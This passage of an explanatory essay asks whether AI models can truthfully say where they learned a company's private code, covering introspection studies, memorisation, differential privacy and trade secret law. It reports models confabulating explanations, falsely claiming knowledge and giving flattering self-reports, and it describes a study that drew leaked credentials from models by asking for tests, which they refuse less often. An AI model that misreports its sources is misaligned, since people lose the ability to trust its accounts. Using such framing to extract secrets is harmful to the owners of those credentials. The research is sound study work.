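The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, and the explanations were at most 48 tokens long, so larger models allowed longer explanations might do better. But the length limit hid few recognisable mentions. A search of all 8,464 explanations found eight that the original count had missed, and the limit had cut seven of those short.

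An explanation can also depend on the expert's opinion without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh looked for such an influence inside the models and found some effects that at first seemed convincing. But in the strongest case among the three main models, a control with scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The fourth model in this part of the study passed one of the tests, but the result had other possible explanations. It is still unclear whether the models had any access to the real cause when they wrote their explanations.

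Afendulev and colleagues asked their models to choose between two sources, while Eftekharizadeh asked an open question. This may be one reason their results look so different. The payments company would probably learn more by asking "Did this name come from the attached file?" than by asking "How did you know our macro?"

Models also claim knowledge they don't have. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models 200 factual questions and gave them a document with a wrong answer to each. The eight included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each counted twice, with and without a separate reasoning stage. When a model adopted the wrong answer, a program checked whether its reasoning used phrases such as "I know" or "from my training" near that answer and did not credit the document.

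The program flagged 15.2% of these responses from Llama 4 Maverick and between 3.6% and 6.2% from the other seven models. A manual review found that about 40% of the flagged responses were false alarms, mainly because a model had used such a phrase while evaluating the planted answer. Assuming that false alarms were equally common for every model, removing them would reduce Llama's rate to about 9% and the others to roughly 2% to 4%.

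The corrected rates may still be too low for cases where a model can choose its source. The study's figures imply that about 70% of the adopted answers came from prompts that told the model to use only the document, which gave it little reason to claim independent knowledge. The program could also miss claims worded differently from the phrases it searched for.

In one example, the planted answer placed The Hague in Douglas County. Llama wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska, but no such village exists. Similarly, if a prompt contains the prefix LDG and the engineer asks how the model knew it, the model might describe an open-source ledger library that does not exist.

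Accurate details don't necessarily make an explanation more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a document that described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, as a politician. It partly accepted the claim under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. Both times its reasoning mentioned that Seki was an astronomer, had co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught the guitar. Jeripity Venkata found 71 pairs of responses in which a model reached opposite conclusions on the same question. With phrases that named a source removed, the reasoning in these pairs scored 0.784 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.817 for pairs whose conclusions agreed. Reading the reasoning would therefore reveal little about why the model had believed or rejected the document.

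### Evidence that models can introspect

Some experiments do show models reporting facts about themselves that would be hard for an outsider to infer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of their own answer to a prompt, such as its second character or whether a number would be even, without writing the answer first. Initially, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common result. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%.

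Binder and colleagues then trained other models on the same kind of facts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o had trained on as many examples of Llama's behaviour. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with more training, its predictions changed too. The method failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

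In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capitals, produces inside a Claude model. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity while it processed an unrelated prompt, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so they couldn't have inferred it from their own output.

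Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing a claim about provenance. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if Claude had written it, and in the next turn Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier internal activity, Claude said it had meant the word. That claim depended on the model's earlier internal state, but it was false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the pattern. Lindsey stresses that introspection still usually fails, and that models often add details they may have made up.

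### How much the introspection results prove

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense must meet two conditions. The model's report must depend on internal information that nobody could get from the prompt alone, and the model must represent its own state as a state, not just react to it.

Singh and colleagues applied the first condition to an experiment on whether models can tell how strongly they favour their own knowledge or a contradictory statement in the prompt. The models had sorted such cases into three groups with 42% to 54% accuracy. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on little more than the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", and these did at least as well. A model might therefore get its score by recognising which facts are well known, without examining which source it had relied on.

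Singh and colleagues added a condition to Lindsey's experiment in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept but nobody altered its internal state. Four open models often reported an injection anyway. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual without being able to identify the cause. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models Lindsey had used.

One reply to this criticism, described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), is that injection is a strong test because the pattern for a concept such as "bread" has no direct connection with the idea of having been injected, so something in the model must link the two. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of the ability in two open models, so it isn't unique to Claude. But the results depended heavily on the prompt. Llama 70B scored 75.2% with no background document and 37.9% with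 one about introspection, while the same kind of document helped the other model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also cites evidence that models which detect an injected concept often confabulate what it was.

The disagreement is partly about what to call introspection. Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's models may have had access to information that outsiders lacked, but question whether this means the models were monitoring their own states. The payments company only needs to know whether the model's reports are accurate, and whether they are more accurate than what an outsider could work out.

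Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison for behaviour. They asked models to predict how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or break a policy in different situations, and compared the predictions with what the models did. The correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28.

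Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no clear improvement in knowledge specific to themselves. Fine-tuning could improve a model's predictions about one kind of behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour. These results suggest that an ordinary model's statements about itself mostly describe AI assistants in general, and Copilot's reply about its training reads like one of those statements. The results don't contradict *Looking Inward*, which tested trained models on much simpler tasks.

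### From present states to past training

In all these experiments, a model reports on its current internal state, its recent output or what it would do next, but where it learned `LDG` is a fact about its past. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own answer by partly computing that answer internally. It can't recompute its training in the same way, because it no longer has access to the training data or its earlier weights.

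Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, come closest to getting a model to report where its knowledge came from. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on facts about famous people in six stages, with different people in each. They replaced the names with random aliases so that earlier knowledge couldn't help. Using the model's internal activity, a simple classifier could tell aliases from the first and last stages apart with about 90% accuracy. After the model was trained for another 30 passes through all the data in mixed order, the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

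Krasheninnikov and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on questions about which stage an alias came from. It learned to answer correctly about 80% of the time, even for aliases that weren't in this extra training. So a model can learn to report something about when it acquired a piece of knowledge.

However, each stage contained thousands of people, and the model never had to identify the document behind a fact. The internal signal also mixed timing with the amount of training. When the researchers trained on one stage for 15 passes instead of five, its data looked more recent. A macro that appears in forty of a company's files might therefore look more recent than one that appears in a single file, even if the model was trained on both in the same week.

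Training a commercial model this way would require examples whose place in the training order was known, and normally only the developer has those. If the developer did this, the model's answers might indicate that `LDG` came from a late round of training on user sessions. That would be a useful lead for the payments company, but it wouldn't show whether the sessions were the company's own or those of a contractor with a copy of the same code.

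A model may also contain information that it can't report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal activity for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one they had changed. Early in the model's training, a classifier could identify the sentence from the internal activity 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. By the end of its main training, the model was right 89.6% of the time with the same settings, but only 37.7% when the researchers made the change at a later layer.

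The classifier could do better than chance even on untrained networks. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that a model may locate such a change from a superficial trace, without any general ability to inspect itself. Their results also mean that a denial is weak evidence, because a model could deny knowing the payments company's code while its internal activity still carried signs of it.

### "I saw your repository" and "I inferred it"

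A model's answer about how it knows a private idiom is little evidence unless the answer depends on what happened in training. Many engineers would treat "I saw your repository" as a confession and dismiss "I inferred it" as an excuse. Others would accept the denial because it fits what they know about language models.

The question itself can encourage a model to say it was trained on the private code. If a sentence about an expert's opinion can change a model's answers as much as it did in Eftekharizadeh's study, a question like "You trained on our repository, didn't you?" could easily influence what the model says about where it learned an idiom. An earlier discussion of leaks in the same chat could have a similar effect.

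Models can also learn denials from their training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced where small models' statements about whether they are conscious come from. The standard denial was almost absent from the text used in the first phase of training, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used later. Šekrst argues that a report is evidence only if the thing it reports helped to cause it, so a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. The same reasoning applies to a model's claims about what code it was trained on. If a developer trains its model to write that it has no access to private repositories, the model will tend to write this whether or not private code was in its training data.

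Models may also say they inferred a private idiom, rather than saw it in training, because that answer is more flattering. Blandfort and Pawar found that models reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, but their study didn't cover training data.

The model's answer might add little evidence either way. Suppose that, when asked whether it has seen the repository, a model trained on it answers yes in 10% of chats and a model not trained on it answers yes in 8%. If the company starts from a 1% chance that its code was in the training data, a yes raises this to about 1.25%, and a no lowers it to about 0.98%. The 10% and 8% are invented, and nobody has published real rates for private code. A yes would count for more if models trained on the code gave that answer much more often than other models.

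The payments company could run its own check by inventing a new macro, perhaps `LDG_CORMORANT`, and asking the model in fresh sessions where it had learned the real macro and the invented one, with the same wording for both. If claims of remembering are equally common for both macros, they are not evidence about the model's training. If they appear only for the real macro, its name may simply look more familiar, so the company would still need to test invented names that look as natural as the real one.

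### Particulars that nobody could guess

A model's claim about where it saw a piece of code becomes useful when it contains details that the company can check. Suppose the model writes that it saw the macro in the payments company's ledger repository, next to a tool called `ldg_pelican`, and that `ldg_gz_read` refuses to unpack more than 48 megabytes. Suppose also that the codename and the limit match the company's private files. The statement about the repository is still weak evidence, but the company has good reason to investigate if neither detail was in the prompt or in anything the model looked up. The codename is stronger evidence than the limit, because a model might guess a fairly round number like 48.

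The same details would be equally strong evidence if the model denied having seen the code. If it produced the company's full table of severity levels and then attributed them to general practice, the company should give the table more weight than the explanation. A wrong detail doesn't show that the model never saw the code either, since models that have seen the code also invent names.

The company also has to count the misses, because an engineer who forwards only the matching name from a list of ten would make a lucky guess look like memorization. Follow-up questions can also spoil the evidence. If the engineer asks "Was it the pelican tool?", the model's next answer can include the codename just because the question supplied it.

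If the model gives correct details, private information has probably reached it, but the details wouldn't show whether that information came from the repository, a contractor's notes or altered copies like those in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The company should save the complete session, including attached files and tool calls, before anyone asks a second question.

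## What can still be kept secret

The details that would best reveal a leak, such as the codename `ldg_pelican` or the table of severity levels, are also the ones a company has the best chance of keeping secret. A model can't work them out, so it has to get them from somewhere. House style is much harder to hide. The table ranks the contents of a private codebase from easiest to hardest for an unexposed model to infer:

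| Part of the codebase | What an unexposed model can infer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and naming rules | Most of them, from a few visible lines | Similar snippets in the prompt halved the edits that IBM's model needed on logging calls |
| Architecture | The usual components, but probably not the company's arrangement of them | No direct test |
| Internal API names | Conventional names, but not codenames | Without documentation, 74% of three models' calls to ndonnx were to functions that exist |
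| Business rules and constants | The kind of rule, but rarely its values | Before training on the commission function, OLMo-3 invented rates for American cities |
| Random credentials | Nothing | A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ equally likely values |

The entry for architecture is the least certain. A model could guess that a payments system has a ledger and a job that reconciles it with the bank's records, but nobody has measured how much more it could guess. A competitor may not need to know the architecture anyway. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) describes PhotoCraft, an AI-built imitation of Photoshop based only on public specifications and observed behaviour. After about two weeks, it matched Photoshop's rendering on 146 of 170 test files.

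Business rules have a similar weakness, because people who use a product can often work them out. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* describes a US case in which competitors of Compulife, a company that sells insurance price data, hired a hacker to collect quotes from its public website. A bot gathered more than 43 million quotes in four days, and the competitors used them to copy part of Compulife's database. If the payments company's fees depend on hidden thresholds, a customer could find them by requesting many quotes.

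A model cannot infer a credential, but it can easily copy one from its training data. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, asked five commercial models to write functions that handle personal data or credentials, and then to write tests for those functions. Tests need realistic inputs, and models refuse requests for tests less often than direct requests for the data. The researchers searched GitHub for the values in the tests, checked the results by hand, and confirmed an average of 92.6 leaks of real personal data or credentials.

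Some of these may be coincidences, because the categories include people's names and short PINs, and the prompts contained realistic examples. A long access key would be very unlikely to match by coincidence. All the confirmed values appeared in public code, so the study shows what can happen to a key after somebody publishes it. It doesn't show how often models reproduce keys from private code.

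### What trade secret law protects

The law protects a trade secret without registration, for as long as the information stays secret and the company makes a reasonable effort to keep it so. The US federal definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), requires the owner to have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily ascertain it "through proper means". Most of the definition dates from 1996, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act amended it in 2016.

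*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has similar requirements. The information must not be generally known or "readily accessible" to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The directive excludes trivial information and the experience and skills employees gain in their normal work.

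The payments company's rule about putting verbs last would probably fail these tests. Competitors would gain almost nothing from knowing it, and engineers who leave the company take the habit with them. A table of fees or fraud thresholds would be much more likely to pass.

Architecture might qualify as secret even if every component is familiar. Dubey (2026) explains in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* that a combination can be secret when each of its parts is public. Combinations are also harder to infer than their individual parts. If a model guessed each of 20 independent design choices correctly 80% of the time, it would get all 20 right about 1% of the time.

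Trade secret law doesn't give the owner a monopoly, so two companies can legally hold the same secret. In the US, "improper means" of acquiring a secret include theft, bribery and breaking a duty of secrecy, but exclude reverse engineering and independent derivation. The EU directive also allows independent discovery, and it lets people take apart a product they lawfully possess unless a valid contract forbids it.

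If a model that never saw the payments company's code infers the company's reconciliation method, the competitor using the model has probably derived the method independently. If the model learned the method from stolen code, a competitor who knew or had reason to know this could be liable. The output's wording wouldn't show which had happened, because models can memorise what a function does and write the function differently.

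Proving independent derivation may be difficult. Mandel and colleagues describe the same problem in copyright law, where companies use a "clean room" to imitate software lawfully. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from it. If a model writes the new code and its training data is undisclosed, outsiders can't confirm that the data excluded the original.

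### Does inference weaken legal protection?

A competitor who works out a secret independently may use it, but the company can still sue anyone who steals it. The company loses protection against everyone only when the information becomes generally known or readily ascertainable. According to Sprankling, most courts decide whether information is readily ascertainable by asking how much time, effort and expense a person would need to obtain it.

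Sprankling argues that courts will eventually use what AI can do to judge whether information is too easily obtained to protect. Customer lists, prices and some business methods could then lose protection, and so could some existing code, because AI can write code. A secret's owner might have to show that no publicly available model would produce the same information from a similar prompt. John Marsh, a trade secrets lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), also expects AI to make more information too easy to obtain to protect. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) presents the argument that information AI can easily assemble from public sources may never have deserved protection.

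Other lawyers expect less disruption. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend argues that existing requirements will probably still protect confidential and highly valuable business information. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Secret Formula* (2025) observes that the few courts to consider secrets recreated by AI have mostly been able to rely on existing law. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, also supports protecting information that can be discovered only with difficulty. As quoted in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), the comment allows a person to claim what they learn through "lengthy and expensive" reverse engineering as a trade secret.

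A court could also decide that a particular use of AI was improper. In the Compulife case, the trial court found nothing improper about copying quotes from a public website. The appeals court said public access alone didn't make the copying proper, because a bot can collect far more than a person could. It compared the case to an earlier one in which a court held photographers liable for flying over an unfinished DuPont factory to learn a secret process. Sprankling thinks courts will generally accept the use of AI, because a model usually draws on many sources and doesn't target one competitor's website.

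A study co-written by the legal scholar Camilla Hrdy suggests that judges and jurors are more likely to find that a defendant misappropriated a secret if the defendant used AI. Hrdy describes the study in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025).

A competitor has to know which of a model's answers is right, but much of this debate concerns whether the model can produce the secret. If a model lists 240 plausible function names and one is real, the real name is still not ascertainable to somebody who can't check. The same is true of fraud thresholds that the company never reveals. But a competitor who wants a good reconciliation method can test the model's code on their own data, and doesn't care whether it matches the payments company's. Good engineering that other programmers could also arrive at is therefore the part of a codebase most likely to lose protection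 through inference.

Programs that a company gives to its customers face a more immediate threat. Mandel and colleagues divide product information into three groups:

- Anyone who uses or opens the product can see some features, and these can't be trade secrets.
- Other features take real work to recover. The law protects these against theft but not against reverse engineering.
- Code that runs only on the company's servers is the safest, because outsiders can study what it does but can't obtain the code.

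AI is making the second group much easier to recover. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering on unfamiliar programs, GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the problems. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9%, at about $13.50 per program, and 88.0% on the first attempt with its safeguards removed. Traditionally, source code can remain a trade secret after the company distributes the compiled program (Gershenson and Pope 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*). But Mandel and colleagues suggest that the law, taken to its logical conclusion, would no longer treat the software in downloadable apps as a trade secret.

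The software inside devices usually has its function names removed, so an engineer who reverse engineers it can recover the logic but has to invent new names. A model given only a company's coding conventions can predict many of the names but much less of the logic. Someone with both the program and a few lines of its source code could recover more than they could from either alone.

As of April 2026, IPWatchdog knew of no reported decision on whether a trade secret becomes readily ascertainable because a model can produce it. Sprankling found no court that had considered whether using AI to obtain a trade secret is improper. The Chambers guide *Trade Secrets 2026* says that vibe coding, in which people have AI write software from plain-language requests, may change what courts accept as independently developed.

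A prominent source-code case did not settle these questions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed claims that OpenAI had hired xAI's employees and encouraged them to steal code. The judge ruled that asking new employees about their past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft.

### What employees give to AI companies

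Courts have begun to rule on whether information people give a chatbot can still be a trade secret. Rebecca Trinidad sued OpenAI in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, claiming among other things that it had misappropriated her trade secrets. IPWatchdog reports that the secrets were AI development frameworks she had created with ChatGPT. The court dismissed the trade secret claim because she had shared the information with OpenAI and had not described any measures to keep it secret.

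In a second case, *United States v. Heppner*, a judge held that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties.

IPWatchdog concludes that sharing a secret with a public AI service without suitable safeguards is legally equivalent to disclosing it to the world. The two decisions don't go that far. Trinidad represented herself and alleged no safeguards, and *Heppner* was about privilege. Neither case involved an engineer who broke an employer's written rules. An employer with such rules would have a better argument that it had taken reasonable measures.

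The terms of an account therefore affect both the risk of training and the company's legal position. These are GitHub's terms from April 2026, OpenAI's as Written Description described them in October 2025, and Anthropic's as IPWatchdog described them in April 2026:

| Company | Individual accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Trains on Copilot sessions unless the user opts out | Does not train on customers' data |
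| OpenAI | Promises no confidentiality, but lets users opt out of training | Enterprise terms bind both sides to confidentiality |
| Anthropic | Policy allows training on conversations and disclosure to third parties | Commercial terms forbid training on customers' data, and some enterprise customers can also limit storage |

The data GitHub may collect from individual users includes comments, file names and repository structure, so it can reveal naming and architecture even if the user shares little code. GitHub excludes sessions in enterprise-owned repositories. This should protect many employers whose engineers use a personal plan, but it wouldn't cover a copy that a contractor keeps in a personal repository.

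GitHub also says it filters out sensitive data. A filter might detect an access key, but is much less likely to flag 48 megabytes as a private limit. Opting out stops future collection but can't remove what a model has already learned.

Business customers can also keep selected files out of Copilot's prompts. GitHub extended this control to two more versions of Copilot in September (*Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*, 2026). The payments company could exclude its fraud rules while letting Copilot read the rest of the ledger code, but an engineer could still paste the rules into another chatbot.

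### Accidental publication

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. A public release included a source map, a debugging file that connects the compact code users run to the readable code that developers write. Claude Code runs on users' computers, so they already had the compact version. The leak gave them the readable version without reverse engineering.

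Any developer that collected public code after the leak could have trained a model on a copy. If an Anthropic engineer later recognised the product's internal names in another company's model, the leak would be an obvious possible source. But it couldn't explain a match in a model that finished training before March.

Publishing a secret by mistake doesn't always end its legal protection. Sprankling cites a California court's view that a secret could stay protected after being posted online if the posting was so obscure or brief that competitors didn't generally learn of it. That argument would be difficult to make for a leak as widely noticed as Claude Code's.

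Under the United States Code, people who learn a secret by accident or mistake can also be liable for using or disclosing it if they found out that it was a secret, and how they had got it, before materially changing their position. A company that discovers such a leak should therefore quickly notify the people who have copies, as well as removing the file. Neither step would remove the code from a model already trained on it.

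### What a fine-tuned model reveals

A company can create a new risk by training a model on its own repository. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning StarCoder2 models of 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters for three passes on 20,000 Java files. The files came from public projects with licences that StarCoder2's developers had excluded from the original training, and the researchers removed near-copies of the original data. They then gave each model up to 250 tokens from the start of a passage and checked whether it could produce the correct next 50.

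The largest model reproduced 54.9% of the test passages from its original training data before fine-tuning and 23.5% afterward. Both figures are for passages with more than three duplicates in the original data, so they probably overstate the risk for a private file that appeared once.

The models forgot some of the old code but memorised some of the new code. The risk was higher for passages repeated in the new data, and longer prompts extracted more code. Smaller models were more likely than larger ones to reveal the fine-tuning data. Extracting code this way requires knowing how a passage starts, which is easier for a former employee than for a stranger.

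Salerno and colleagues also examined 2,000 extractable passages by hand. The models were most likely to memorise licence text and "data carriers", code whose main job is to hold data. Fine-tuning made them forget much of the licence text, but the data carriers remained extractable. Tables of fees or severity levels are data carriers, and they are also the part of the payments company's codebase that would be hardest for a model to infer if it had never been shown the code.

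*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* found the opposite, that larger models memorised more. The two studies used different models, programming languages and training settings, so a company shouldn't rely on model size to protect its code.

### Differential privacy

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* also tested differential privacy, a defence that limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Ordinary training averages the weight changes calculated from a batch of examples and applies the result. The private version calculates each example's change separately, shrinks any that are too large, averages them, and adds random noise before updating the weights. The model still learns patterns shared by many examples, but the effect of a single example is mostly lost in the noise.

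Two numbers, ε and δ, describe the guarantee. For any possible output:

P(output, if the example was in the data) ≤ e^ε × P(output, if it was not) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The study used values of 0.1, 1 and 10, which allow the example to multiply the probability of an output by up to about 1.1, 2.7 and 22,000 respectively. Suppose an unexposed model would guess the payments company's table of 12 severity levels once in 17 million attempts. Ignoring δ, an exposed model could produce it at most about once in 760 attempts with ε at 10, or once in 6 million with ε at 1.

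But δ can't always be ignored. The study set it to one divided by the number of training examples, which was probably a few thousand. With ε at 1, the guarantee would allow a chance of about one in a few thousand. This is an upper limit, and the actual risk could be far lower, so tests of what the models reproduce are also needed.

The researchers fine-tuned six models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on Python code from 25 popular projects created after the models' release. Each model had an ordinary version and three private ones. To measure memorisation, they took 3,000 passages of 100 tokens from the training data, gave the models the first half of each and checked whether they reproduced the second half.

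Differential privacy substantially reduced memorisation for every type of code tested, and it worked best on the types that models memorised most. In one example, a model reproduced the format of a passage containing an email address but not the address itself.

The private models predicted text slightly less well, but they could still write working code, and some did better than the ordinary versions. Training time and energy use did not change significantly. These results come from fine-tuning fairly small models, so they don't show that a developer could train a frontier model from scratch this way with as little effect on performance, training time or energy use.

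Differential privacy also protects a secret that appears only once much better than one that is repeated. The study's guarantee applies to one training example at a time, and it weakens as more examples contain the same information. For a macro found in 40 examples, the exponent ε becomes 40ε. Even with ε at 1, the multiplier is then about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is no limit in practice. Differential privacy therefore suits a company that wants its model to learn its conventions without memorising individual constants, but the company can't rely on it to hide the conventions.

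### Practical measures

The payments company doesn't need to spend much on hiding its word order or its macros. A model can learn most of them from one open file, and a competitor would gain little from knowing them.

Credentials should be random and stay out of the code. A separate, access-controlled system can supply them when the program runs. The company should replace any key that has ever been in a repository, even if somebody deleted it within minutes, because Lasso's searches found keys from repositories that their owners had already made private. A model can still memorise a cancelled key, but nobody can use that key to get in.

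Obscure names shouldn't serve as passwords. If anyone who sends a request to `ledger_admin_override` can change an account, the company relies on nobody guessing the name, and a model could suggest it within a few hundred tries. The server should check who is making the request and what they are allowed to do. The company should also reserve its internal package names in public registries to prevent dependency confusion attacks.

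The company should run its most valuable rules on its own servers instead of in an app or a library it gives to partner banks. Limits on automated requests would make those rules harder to reconstruct from outside. If the company fine-tunes a model on its repository, it should restrict access to the model as strictly as access to the code, because people can extract some of that code by prompting the model.

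Contracts have to cover everyone who holds a copy of the code. Employees should use business accounts whose terms forbid training, under a written policy that bans personal accounts for company work. IPWatchdog also recommends staff training, access logs and limits on who may enter secrets into AI tools. According to IPWatchdog, an enterprise licence alone probably won't count as reasonable measures, though this is an open question. Contractors and suppliers should accept the same ban on training and agree to delete the code when their work ends. Supplier contracts should also forbid selling the code in a bankruptcy.
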